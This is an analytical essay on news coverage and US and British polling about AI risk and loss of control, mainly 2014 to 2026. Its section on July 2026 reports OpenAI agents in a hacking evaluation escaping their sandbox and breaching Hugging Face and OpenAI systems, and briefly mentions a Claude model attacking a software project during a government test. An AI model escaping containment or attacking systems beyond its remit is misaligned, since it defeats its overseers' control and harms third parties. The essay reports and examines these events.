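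It is hard to say whether control of AI took up more of the news than it had before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a baseline from articles published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, all with AI in the title or first paragraph. They found an "unforeseen risk, or run-away train" in 9% of them, and a threat to humanity's existence in only a few.

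The three papers were cautious about AI, mostly because it didn't work well enough. More than half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present, and only five articles were mainly about the future. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used it tended to criticise it as hype.

The 9% in this study is a share of articles centred on AI in three elite American papers, while the 7% in the 27-country study is a share of articles about harm from around the world. Neither figure suggests that the press was preoccupied with losing control of AI.

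### Who worried about what

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), from the same team as the 27-country study, looked more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used 12,385 articles from the same period but sorted the harms with a different list of seven categories. This time GPT-4o matched the human labels well.

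Emphasis varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of the South African articles but 25% of the Israeli ones. The category closest to the control question, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 21% of the Israeli articles and 20% of the American ones. That category also includes machines that are merely unreliable, which was the most common complaint before ChatGPT too, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 7% for existential risk.

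American outlets covered different parts of this category depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets tended to describe AI's limitations, such as ChatGPT's lack of "a real moral compass", while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control over civilisation. The 27-country study found a similar but modest gap. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles on harm.

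This does not mean fear of losing control became a right-wing cause. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles in the six-country study, and their most frequent concern was that people would misuse AI. Many of their examples involved political opponents, such as a government that uses AI to "push a leftist agenda". Left-leaning outlets similarly warned that their opponents would use AI to spread far-right conspiracy theories.

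Some of the alarm in American coverage may have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They asked two language models to state the moral of each of 8,924 AI stories and 4,000 non-AI stories from the same outlets. North American stories more often had morals about caution, a group that includes risk, responsibility, ethics and regulation.

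But North American news was more negative in general. The models rated about 33% of its AI stories as negative, compared with 41% of its other stories. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of AI stories were negative. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for this difference in tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and elsewhere shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

Studies of tone over time find small or mixed changes. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, analysed 14,752 articles from American outlets. The articles' language became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, while their discussion of the future became more hopeful. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles from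 ten technology outlets and found that positive and negative language both increased after ChatGPT's release, and that regulation became a more prominent topic. A review of 30 earlier studies, cited by the Reuters Institute, found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Coverage of runaway AI could have doubled without changing any of these results if stories about profits also increased.

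### Counts that reach 2025

Few studies extend past 2024. Of those that do, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers the longest period. It includes every article that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025. The share of articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term, such as "threat", "fear" or "crisis", rose from 0.31% to 7.70%, with most of the increase coming after 2022.

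These are percentages of all the newspaper's articles, not just its AI articles, so they would rise with AI coverage even if the coverage didn't change its subject. The rule also includes articles that use AI language and risk language about separate subjects, such as one about a company's AI products that mentions a banking crisis in another paragraph. Shen found some articles like this when reading a sample.

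Shen used software to group the articles into topics and match the words in each topic to the seven risk categories that Allaham and colleagues had used. No topic matched "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The newspaper did run such stories, including one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", but they weren't common or distinctive enough to form a topic that matched.

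Some stories about control may have been given another label. The series that Shen labels "misinformation" peaked mainly on news about the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and technology companies' safety commitments, and such stories could easily discuss control. The labels are too rough to show that control was missing from the newspaper, but they suggest that it was not one of the newspaper's main AI subjects.

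Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports a hand-coded analysis of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. The coders rated 47% of them positive and 32% neutral. A Danish reader of business news would therefore have seen mostly positive or neutral coverage of AI in 2025, the year of the most extreme warnings yet. The study can't measure how the press covered the question of control, because stories about companies that adopt AI are unlikely to discuss superintelligence.

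### The forecasts of 2025

Those warnings came from a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a long scenario, "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Yudkowsky had already called in *Time* for AI development to be shut down. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical reply from the University of Tunis, discusses the two works together.

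El Louadi argues that both works depend on a chain of three claims, which he traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Nick Bostrom in 2014. The claims are that AI that can improve itself will set off an intelligence explosion, that the explosion will produce superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will have goals that conflict with people's and will kill them. Anyone who rejects one of these claims can reject the conclusion. El Louadi summarises the two works as saying that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This is a stronger claim than the book's title, which is conditional on somebody building such a system and gives no date.

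In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters of 2015 and 2023, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The statement mentioned control explicitly, unlike the extinction statement of 2023, so a coder could easily classify it.

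The book, the scenario and the statement all concerned machines that did not yet exist. Reporters covering them had to quote people who believed the predictions and people who doubted them, as reporters had done with Bill Joy in 2000 and Stephen Hawking in 2014. Readers could decide that the believers were wrong and ignore the subject.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a security breach. A few days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

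OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and describes them as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test.

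This was a loss of control in the plain sense that an AI system went past a limit its company had set, without the company's permission. The loss was limited, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack something and had chosen to remove some of the protections. According to OpenAI, the agents were still pursuing the task they had been given. Bart Selman had worried about this kind of problem in 2015.

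Reporters described the incident in quite different ways:

- On 22 July Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, told readers of *Scientific American* that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". The line under the headline was less dramatic, and presented the incident as a sign of how good new models were becoming at hacking.
- The same day, the technology site Engadget published Moon (2026), *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, with a summary that called the models "the culprit".
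- On 28 July Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, on the technology site BGR, wrote that the agent "took it upon itself" to attack a rival company, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed at first.
- On 29 July Engadget followed up with Moon's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026). Within a week, "rogue agent" had become a label that needed no explanation.
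- On 27 August, after OpenAI released its report, the trade site eSecurity Planet ran Underhill (2026), *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. The summary described a breach during security testing, and neither it nor the headline used the word "rogue".

The word "rogue" suggests an agent that turned against its makers. OpenAI said the models were trying too hard to pass a test, a less sinister account that the company had an obvious interest in giving. But that account is also closer to Bostrom's paperclip example, in which an AI does harm without rebelling. Calling the models "rogue" may therefore have made that lesson harder to see.

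Several of the headlines also described a group of agents as one. OpenAI's report describes two models running as many agents, which had unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another. The headlines in *Scientific American* and BGR, and Engadget's second headline, referred to a single agent. One escaped agent is easier to picture than a group of programs that share information, and it resembles HAL and the Terminator.

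Researchers had noticed this style of writing before the incident. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), from the University of Málaga, set out to measure "AI anxiety" in European and American headlines, its term for the feeling conveyed by news that presents AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. The three-newspaper study publicised by the University of Manchester proposed that such coverage is better understood as drama than as hype, with journalists taking part in the story as well as reporting it. The July 2026 story of a machine that frees itself and attacks a rival fits that description well, although the underlying event was real.

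OpenAI was also the main source for the early stories. In the year before ChatGPT, Vicsek and colleagues had found that 71% of articles quoting only people with a stake in an AI product were mainly positive. But the headlines on these stories were unfriendly. *Scientific American* and Engadget both made the company's announcement sound like a confession by writing that it "admits" what happened.

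In the same month as the Hugging Face incident, a Claude model made by Anthropic attacked a real software project during a British government test. Reporters could now write about specific incidents with dates, victims and companies that had to answer questions, and then about the lawsuits and diplomacy that followed.

The incident shows that news outlets could now report the question of control as an event. The headlines come from four technology and science outlets, which were more likely than most to cover a breach at an AI company, so they don't establish that control had come to dominate AI news. The counts above all end before July 2026, and none of them covers television. Researchers could use newspaper archives and broadcast captions to measure control's share of AI coverage that summer.

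### Human-like machines and the people who use them

In January 1990, *Scientific American* published John Searle's argument against machine understanding. Its later story about OpenAI's agent described an AI system that ran amok and freed itself, but did not discuss whether the system understood anything. Phrases such as "took it upon itself" use the language of minds but, like "AI said" in the coverage after ChatGPT, they are weak evidence that the writer had a view on machine consciousness.

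Attempts to count descriptions of AI as human-like have the same problem. Graves-Sandriman found words that likened generative AI to a person in 35 of the 240 British articles from 2023 (14.6%), and words that presented it as revolutionary in 63.8%. Most of the examples of likening AI to a person describe what a product is like to use. One article said that ChatGPT could answer questions "in a human-like manner", and another quoted a description of Meta's assistant as something users could interact with "like a person".

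The coding rules make this figure a poor measure of how often the press discussed whether AI has a mind. Graves-Sandriman searched for words by computer, then read each article and removed any word that the writer had negated or questioned. This was sensible for a study of how the press presented the technology, but the count could have left out an article asking whether a chatbot really understands language as a human does and still included a promotional description of a friendly assistant.

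People who worked with AI also tended to discuss its role more than its inner life. Anthis and colleagues call one of their three main debates "mind", but most of it concerned whether AI was a tool or something more like a coworker or companion. Sergio, the software engineer who disliked the word "catastrophic", thought the AI coworker was mainly a marketing ploy. Charles imagined an AI friend that would study with a child through twelve years of school. Mark, who worked for a company that builds emotional AI, said that people who meet an empathetic chatbot "have a hard time believing it's not a human being". Deepak had decided to have humanlike conversations only with other people.

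None of these remarks depends on the question that divided Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers in *Time* in 1996. A child can become attached to a chatbot whether or not the chatbot feels anything, and a company can sell more of a product that seems to care. In the Twitter data, the researchers found "sentience" in a cluster with the names of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Their cluster about companionship included words for elderly people and for ElliQ, a robot companion designed for them. This suggests that people largely discussed whether machines can feel separately from what machines do for lonely people, at least until the Twitter data end in April 2023.

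In the 27-country study, cognitive risks appeared about twice as often as existential risk. In the six-country study, a narrower category for over-reliance and loss of human agency reached 9.3%, the lowest of the seven categories. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets warned about doctors who accept an AI system's advice without checking it, while right-leaning ones were more likely to warn that AI would deepen loneliness.

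Even these figures miss some of the most striking stories about people who treat a program as a partner. Jaswant Singh Chail, a British man, planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and his chatbot companion, Sarai, encouraged him. The 27-country study counted this case under content safety, together with violent and abusive text, so it did not add to the count for companionship.

Companion chatbots became a bigger story in October 2024, when the mother of a Florida teenager sued the company Character.AI. Her son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Reporters asked why he had become so attached to the chatbot and whether the company should have protected him. They did not need to ask whether it had feelings, because the harm did not depend on that.

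In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned of what he called "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness without having it. He feared that people would believe these systems were conscious and start to campaign for their rights. Margaret Mitchell had expressed a similar concern during the LaMDA affair, but Suleyman was talking about products like his own company's.

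Suleyman assumed in his warning that the machines are not conscious, but other stories treated this as an open question. In April 2025 Anthropic announced research on "model welfare", including whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. The company did not claim that its models were conscious, but that August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models could be harmed.

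Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, who had been sure in 2023 that Bing wasn't sentient, wrote about the welfare research in April and asked whether conscious AI systems should have rights. He interviewed Kyle Fish, Anthropic's welfare researcher, who put the chance that Claude or another current system was conscious at around 15%. Unlike the stories about companions, Roose's article returned to the old question of whether machines have minds. The question now had a new practical consequence, because the owners of a machine that might suffer would have to consider how they treat it.

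Most of the coverage described here was about how people are affected by believing that a machine has a mind, and less of it was about whether that belief might be true. This judgement rests on a few prominent examples, because the studies that count AI harms have no category for articles about machine consciousness.

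## What surveys show about public belief and worry

Article counts show what reporters wrote about AI, but readers may have believed something else. Polls can check this, though their questions measure different things. The same woman might say she is worried about AI wiping out humanity when an interviewer raises it, not think of AI when asked to name the country's biggest problem, and consider extinction very unlikely. Headlines about public fear can report prompted worry, AI's rank among other problems, or belief that disaster is likely, and these measures give very different numbers.

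### Before the warnings of 2014

*Time* asked on its cover in 1996 whether machines could think, but pollsters seem not to have asked the public. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of American polling on automation and AI, skips from 1965 to 2008. In the 1965 poll, by Louis Harris, 8% of people said that automation at work threatened them. A telephone poll of 1,000 adults from February 1993, which Farley presented in *Time*, instead asked, "Have computers made your life better?" According to Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression*, about half of those polled three years after Deep Blue's match recognised the computer's name, roughly the same share as recognised the *Baywatch* actress Carmen Electra. A 1990s poll question about thinking machines may still turn up in an archive, but for now the share of Americans who believed machines could think is unknown.

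The best evidence from that era is a 1987 poll in which Cambridge Reports asked Americans how computers with artificial intelligence would affect society as a whole if scientists could build them. 39% expected more harm than good. When the Monmouth University Poll repeated the question, 42% did in 2015, a difference small enough to be sampling error, and 41% did in early 2023.

The proportion expecting more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015, while the proportion expecting equal amounts of each rose from 29% to 43%. Some of that rise probably came from people who had previously given no opinion, since about 12% chose none of the three answers in 1987, compared with only 4% in 2015.

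Nearly four in ten Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good ten years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. These figures suggest that the public did not simply move from curiosity about clever machines to fear of them. However, the question didn't specify the kind of harm, and many respondents may have been thinking about jobs.

### Worry about human survival

In its 2015 poll, Monmouth also asked 1,005 adults how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". It interviewed them by telephone between 30 March and 2 April, a few months after the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Forty-four per cent were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat), while 28% were not too worried and 27% not worried at all.

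Earlier in the interview, the pollsters had defined AI for everyone as the ability of machines to make decisions and think much as people do, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". They then asked whether people were afraid of it, but never asked whether computers could think. Someone who found the idea of a thinking machine eerie might have worried less about a program that sorts search results.

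People with more education were less likely to be worried. Among college graduates, 28% were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. The share who were worried hardly varied with how much people had heard about recent AI developments. It was 44% among those who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing.

The same people judged five possible uses of AI, and their answers didn't closely match how dangerous each use was. Sixty-seven per cent thought self-driving delivery trucks were a bad idea, but only 54% thought the same of armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. Worry about jobs may explain some of this, because 72% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy.

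British opinion looked similar. In a 2016 YouGov poll for the British Science Association, more than a third of adults saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Monmouth repeated its question about extinction in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and found that the proportion of Americans who were worried had risen from 44% to 55% in eight years. This is the most useful comparison available on extinction because the wording stayed the same. Over the same period, the proportion expecting AI to do more harm than good to society did not rise.

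The highest figure comes from September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a total of 73%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44% from 2015 or the later 55%, because "concerned" is a milder word than "worried" and it is easier to accept that something could *potentially* threaten survival. Worry probably did grow after 2023, since 18 points is a large difference for wording alone to produce, but nobody can say by how much.

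Quinnipiac also asked Americans to choose between two concerns, and 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Few other polls separate loss of control from other harms as well. A headline reporting only the 73% would give the impression that most people mainly feared machines acting on their own.

Eight in ten Americans nevertheless thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and the same proportion wanted it to protect American workers, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its figure from the same poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted AI development slowed rather than stopped. The eight-in-ten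 figure for human control is less impressive than it looks, because few people would tell a pollster that this should *not* be a priority, and the question involved no trade-off.

### Worry and expectation

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, took Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening human survival. This is true in the weak sense that people who worry about something consider it possible. They may still think it unlikely, since a person can be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

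Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in June 2018 through the polling company YouGov. Respondents read a description of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and were asked what its overall effect on humanity would be. Twelve per cent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and 22% chose "on balance bad". Another 21% expected the effect to be good on balance, and 5% expected it to be extremely good.

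About one American in eight expected something as bad as extinction, three years after 44% had told Monmouth pollsters they were worried about it. Even one in eight may be too high, because anyone who foresaw permanent mass unemployment could also reasonably have chosen "extremely bad".

More of the survey's respondents supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%) after reading a short explanation. Most (82%) also agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management. That question came from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, which found 88% agreement in 2017. Like the demand for human control, this agreement is weak evidence of what people fear, because a keen supporter of AI could share it.

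Zhang and Dafoe also tested how AI ranked among other dangers. They took fifteen global risks from a World Economic Forum report and asked each person to estimate, for five chosen at random, how likely each was within ten years and how severe it would be. People rated extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks as both likely and severe. They rated harmful consequences of AI, like those of synthetic biology, among the less likely and less severe risks.

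This low ranking is odd, because the typical respondent also gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that most people may not have regarded AI as a major danger, or may have thought the danger would come some years after the machines did. The second explanation would reconcile the ranking with the 12% who foresaw something extremely bad.

Answers about a separate list of thirteen problems for governments and companies to manage followed a similar pattern. People gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy. They ranked AI systems that act against their users' values lower, in a middle group with biased hiring and unemployment. They thought an AI failure that kills at least a tenth of humanity was even less likely. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering the top four problems heavily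 at the time. Agenda-setting theory would predict this match between coverage and priorities, although events such as data leaks could have driven both.

These rankings come from lists that the researchers supplied. An open question like Gallup's is a tougher test, because it asks people to name the country's most important problem without offering AI as an answer. The ranking also dates from 2018, and AI may have risen since ChatGPT's release.

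For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 Americans in June 2024 to rate how likely various outcomes of AI were within ten years. Respondents rated existential risks as less likely than AI's benefits, and clearly less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

### The rise after 2021

The Pew Research Center has the best yearly series on general unease about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The percentages below show how many people answered "more concerned than excited" and come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

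| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The latest figures come from 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026. Nearly all of the national increase came in one step, between December 2022 and August 2023. Roser points out that Pew worded the question differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after a short definition. The different wording probably doesn't matter much, since the large increase came later.

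Overall concern stayed flat after 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the rise among younger adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the proportion of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

Pew's question leaves people to decide what they are concerned about, while a question repeated by Research!America lists specific harms. *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI presented significant risks to their quality of life, through "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data", rose from about 33% to 49% by January 2026. The share who preferred a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives fell from about 52% to 43%. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research,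 dates its first survey to 2020 in one place and August 2023 in another, so the speed of the change is uncertain. The change is in the same direction as Pew's, and none of the listed harms involves losing control of AI.

The answers a survey offers can affect its results as much as the question does. In Pew's 2026 survey, 37% took the middle option and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. It offered no middle option, and 34% gave the positive answer. The negative shares were nearly the same, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac. A reporter could therefore write, within a few months and with equally good evidence, that either one in eleven Americans or one in three was positive about AI.

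The two questions also differ in subject, since one asks how people feel about AI and the other asks what effects they expect. But Gallup's May survey of 3,270 adults, which also offered a middle answer, likewise found 9% on the positive side. Roser compared five surveys from 2026, excluding polls of volunteers who sign up online, and found more negative than positive answers in all five.

Party differences in concern about AI don't clearly match the news coverage. Right-leaning outlets had given existential risk slightly more attention than left-leaning ones, but in Pew's 2026 survey 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap was wider that September in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People may be reacting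 more to jobs or to who is in government than to what their side's outlets write about extinction.

### Belief in machine minds

If worry about control had replaced the older question about machine minds, belief in those minds might have fallen as worry grew. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run a survey that bears on this. Jacy Reese Anthis, who also led the study of AI debates in newspapers and on Twitter, published the 2021 and 2023 results with colleagues as *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

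In 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI system was already sentient, meaning able to have feelings or experiences. People credited AI with more mental abilities than they had in 2021 and had more moral concern for it. Worry about AI also grew over the same period, rising by 15 points on Pew's measure.

Some people may have worried about AI because they thought it had a mind or might soon get one. In the 2023 survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Nick Bostrom had treated sentience and intelligence as separate issues, but much of the public apparently opposed both kinds of AI.

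Estimates of belief in AI consciousness also depend on wording. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 Americans saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experience. Respondents answered on a scale, so the two-thirds included people who thought it very unlikely. To be counted in the Sentience Institute's one in five, people had to say that sentient AI existed. Neither number can be compared with the 1990s, and people can believe that a chatbot might feel something without caring much about the question.

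### Whether coverage moves opinion

The timing of Pew's jump fits the idea that news coverage frightened people. The Bing conversations, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys. But in the same months, millions of people first tried a chatbot, heard about one at work or caught a student using one, and a yearly poll cannot separate these causes.

Another comparison suggests that alarming news does not always make people more pessimistic about how AI will affect them. Quinnipiac asked its question about good and harm in daily life in March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the stories about a "rogue agent", and again in September, after them. The proportion expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%. A question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of escaped agents. Quinnipiac's question about human survival might have shown a change, but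 there is no earlier figure to compare.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message because researchers assign messages at random. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) edited a *New York Times* article about software that reads human emotions. One version kept only the benefits, such as better medical treatment, another kept only the dangers, a third kept both, and a fourth kept neither. In March 2018, 176 students each read one version and then answered questions about their feelings and opinions.

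Reading about benefits alone or dangers alone had no detectable effect on any of the twelve outcomes, including worry about human survival. The one significant result was a combined effect on positive feelings, which were highest among students who read about both. Obozintsev suggested that admitting the dangers made the article more credible, but chance is at least as good an explanation. She ran about three dozen tests, and one or two would be expected to reach significance even if the articles had no effect.

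The frightening version concerned insurers who raise a depressed customer's fees and employers who monitor bored staff, not a loss of control over AI. Yet when Obozintsev asked students what came to mind when they heard about AI, most mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever article they had just read. One answered "Robot apocalypse," and several named *The Terminator*. A few paragraphs about mood-reading software were unlikely to change those associations.

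*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, run in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 adults. The research team included Obozintsev's thesis supervisor. One group read a sentence about AI making life better and solving the world's problems. A second read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a phrase close to what Hawking told the BBC. A third read both sentences, and a control group read neither. The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

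Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 in the control group. The difference between the hope and fear groups was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 of a standard deviation. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The experiment also tested the kinds of pictures that AI researchers had complained about for years. Each person saw either no picture or pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly robots, or film villains including a Terminator. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they did matter in combination with the sentences. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who got the hopeful sentence with the voice assistants to 2.22 among those who got the frightening sentence with the film villains. The picture seems to do more when the text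 is frightening too, so researchers who objected to a Terminator above a sober article may have been worrying about the less harmful case.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey tested whether warnings about an AI arms race changed people's views on policy. Some respondents read a short news item in which Hawking warned that a US-China arms race could lead to catastrophic war and called for AI that serves all of humanity. Reading it did not change their views on military AI or on cooperation with China. A similar warning from Musk slightly reduced support for investing more in military AI.

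All three experiments measured the effect of one short message, immediately afterwards. Years of repeated stories could have a larger effect, or the effect of each story could fade quickly. The control groups had also had earlier exposure, since everyone in them grew up with the same films. Still, the results suggest that a single alarming article is unlikely to change many minds.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

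Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about AI causing human extinction distract readers from its present harms, as Timnit Gebru and other critics had argued. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

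The extinction headlines modestly increased people's belief that AI could cause existential harm, raising ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The rise was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

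One result suggested that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and used the same scale. In all the experiments, people remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

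This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments could not test another part of the critics' argument, which concerns institutions. A participant could give every danger a ten, but an editor who runs an extinction story on the front page has to leave another story off it, and a legislature has only so many days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the similar point that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

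Campaigners have a different reason to doubt the value of extinction stories. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works. Their advice fits the polls, in which Americans readily say they are concerned about human survival but consistently rate harms closer to their own lives as more likely.

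## Why the discussion changed

Worry about losing control of AI has entered the news in bursts. It grew after 2009, jumped in late 2014 and 2015, seems to have declined by 2020 and rose again in 2023. There are at least five explanations for this pattern, and each implies different timing.

| Explanation | When stories about control should increase |
|---|---|
| Capability: AI became powerful enough for control to matter | After big technical advances, and for as long as progress continues |
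| Celebrity: famous scientists and executives made the warning newsworthy | Just after they speak |
| Advocacy: donors and campaign groups built and spread the message | After groups get money and launch campaigns |
| Company interest: AI companies gain from talk of powerful AI | Around product launches and fundraising |
| Exhaustion: no chess win or chatbot could settle whether machines think, so reporters moved on | After stories about machine minds decline |

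### Capability

The best evidence that AI's growing capability changed the discussion comes from researchers who changed their minds. In DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, Geoffrey Hinton says he had thought machines smarter than people were "way off".

Yoshua Bengio describes his change of mind more fully in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people might lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but carried on with his work. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

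When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. Its successor, GPT-4, was visibly better at reasoning. By the time he wrote the essay, he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio's case is about as close to a test of the capability explanation as one person's experience can provide, because he had known the argument since 2019 and the machines were what changed. He was writing after the fact, but his earlier view is on record. In 2019 he told the BBC that superintelligence was very far off.

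Improvements in AI's capabilities may also explain why articles about AI used the language of danger more often after November 2022. Much of that language concerned fraud and cheating in exams, but those worries also depend on programs being able to write well.

Advances in AI capability explain the shift in 2014 less well. The AI program in the news that summer was Eugene Goostman, a harmless chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. Researchers such as Bart Selman had noticed that machine perception was starting to work, which probably helped change opinion within the field, but few newspaper readers could have seen that progress for themselves.

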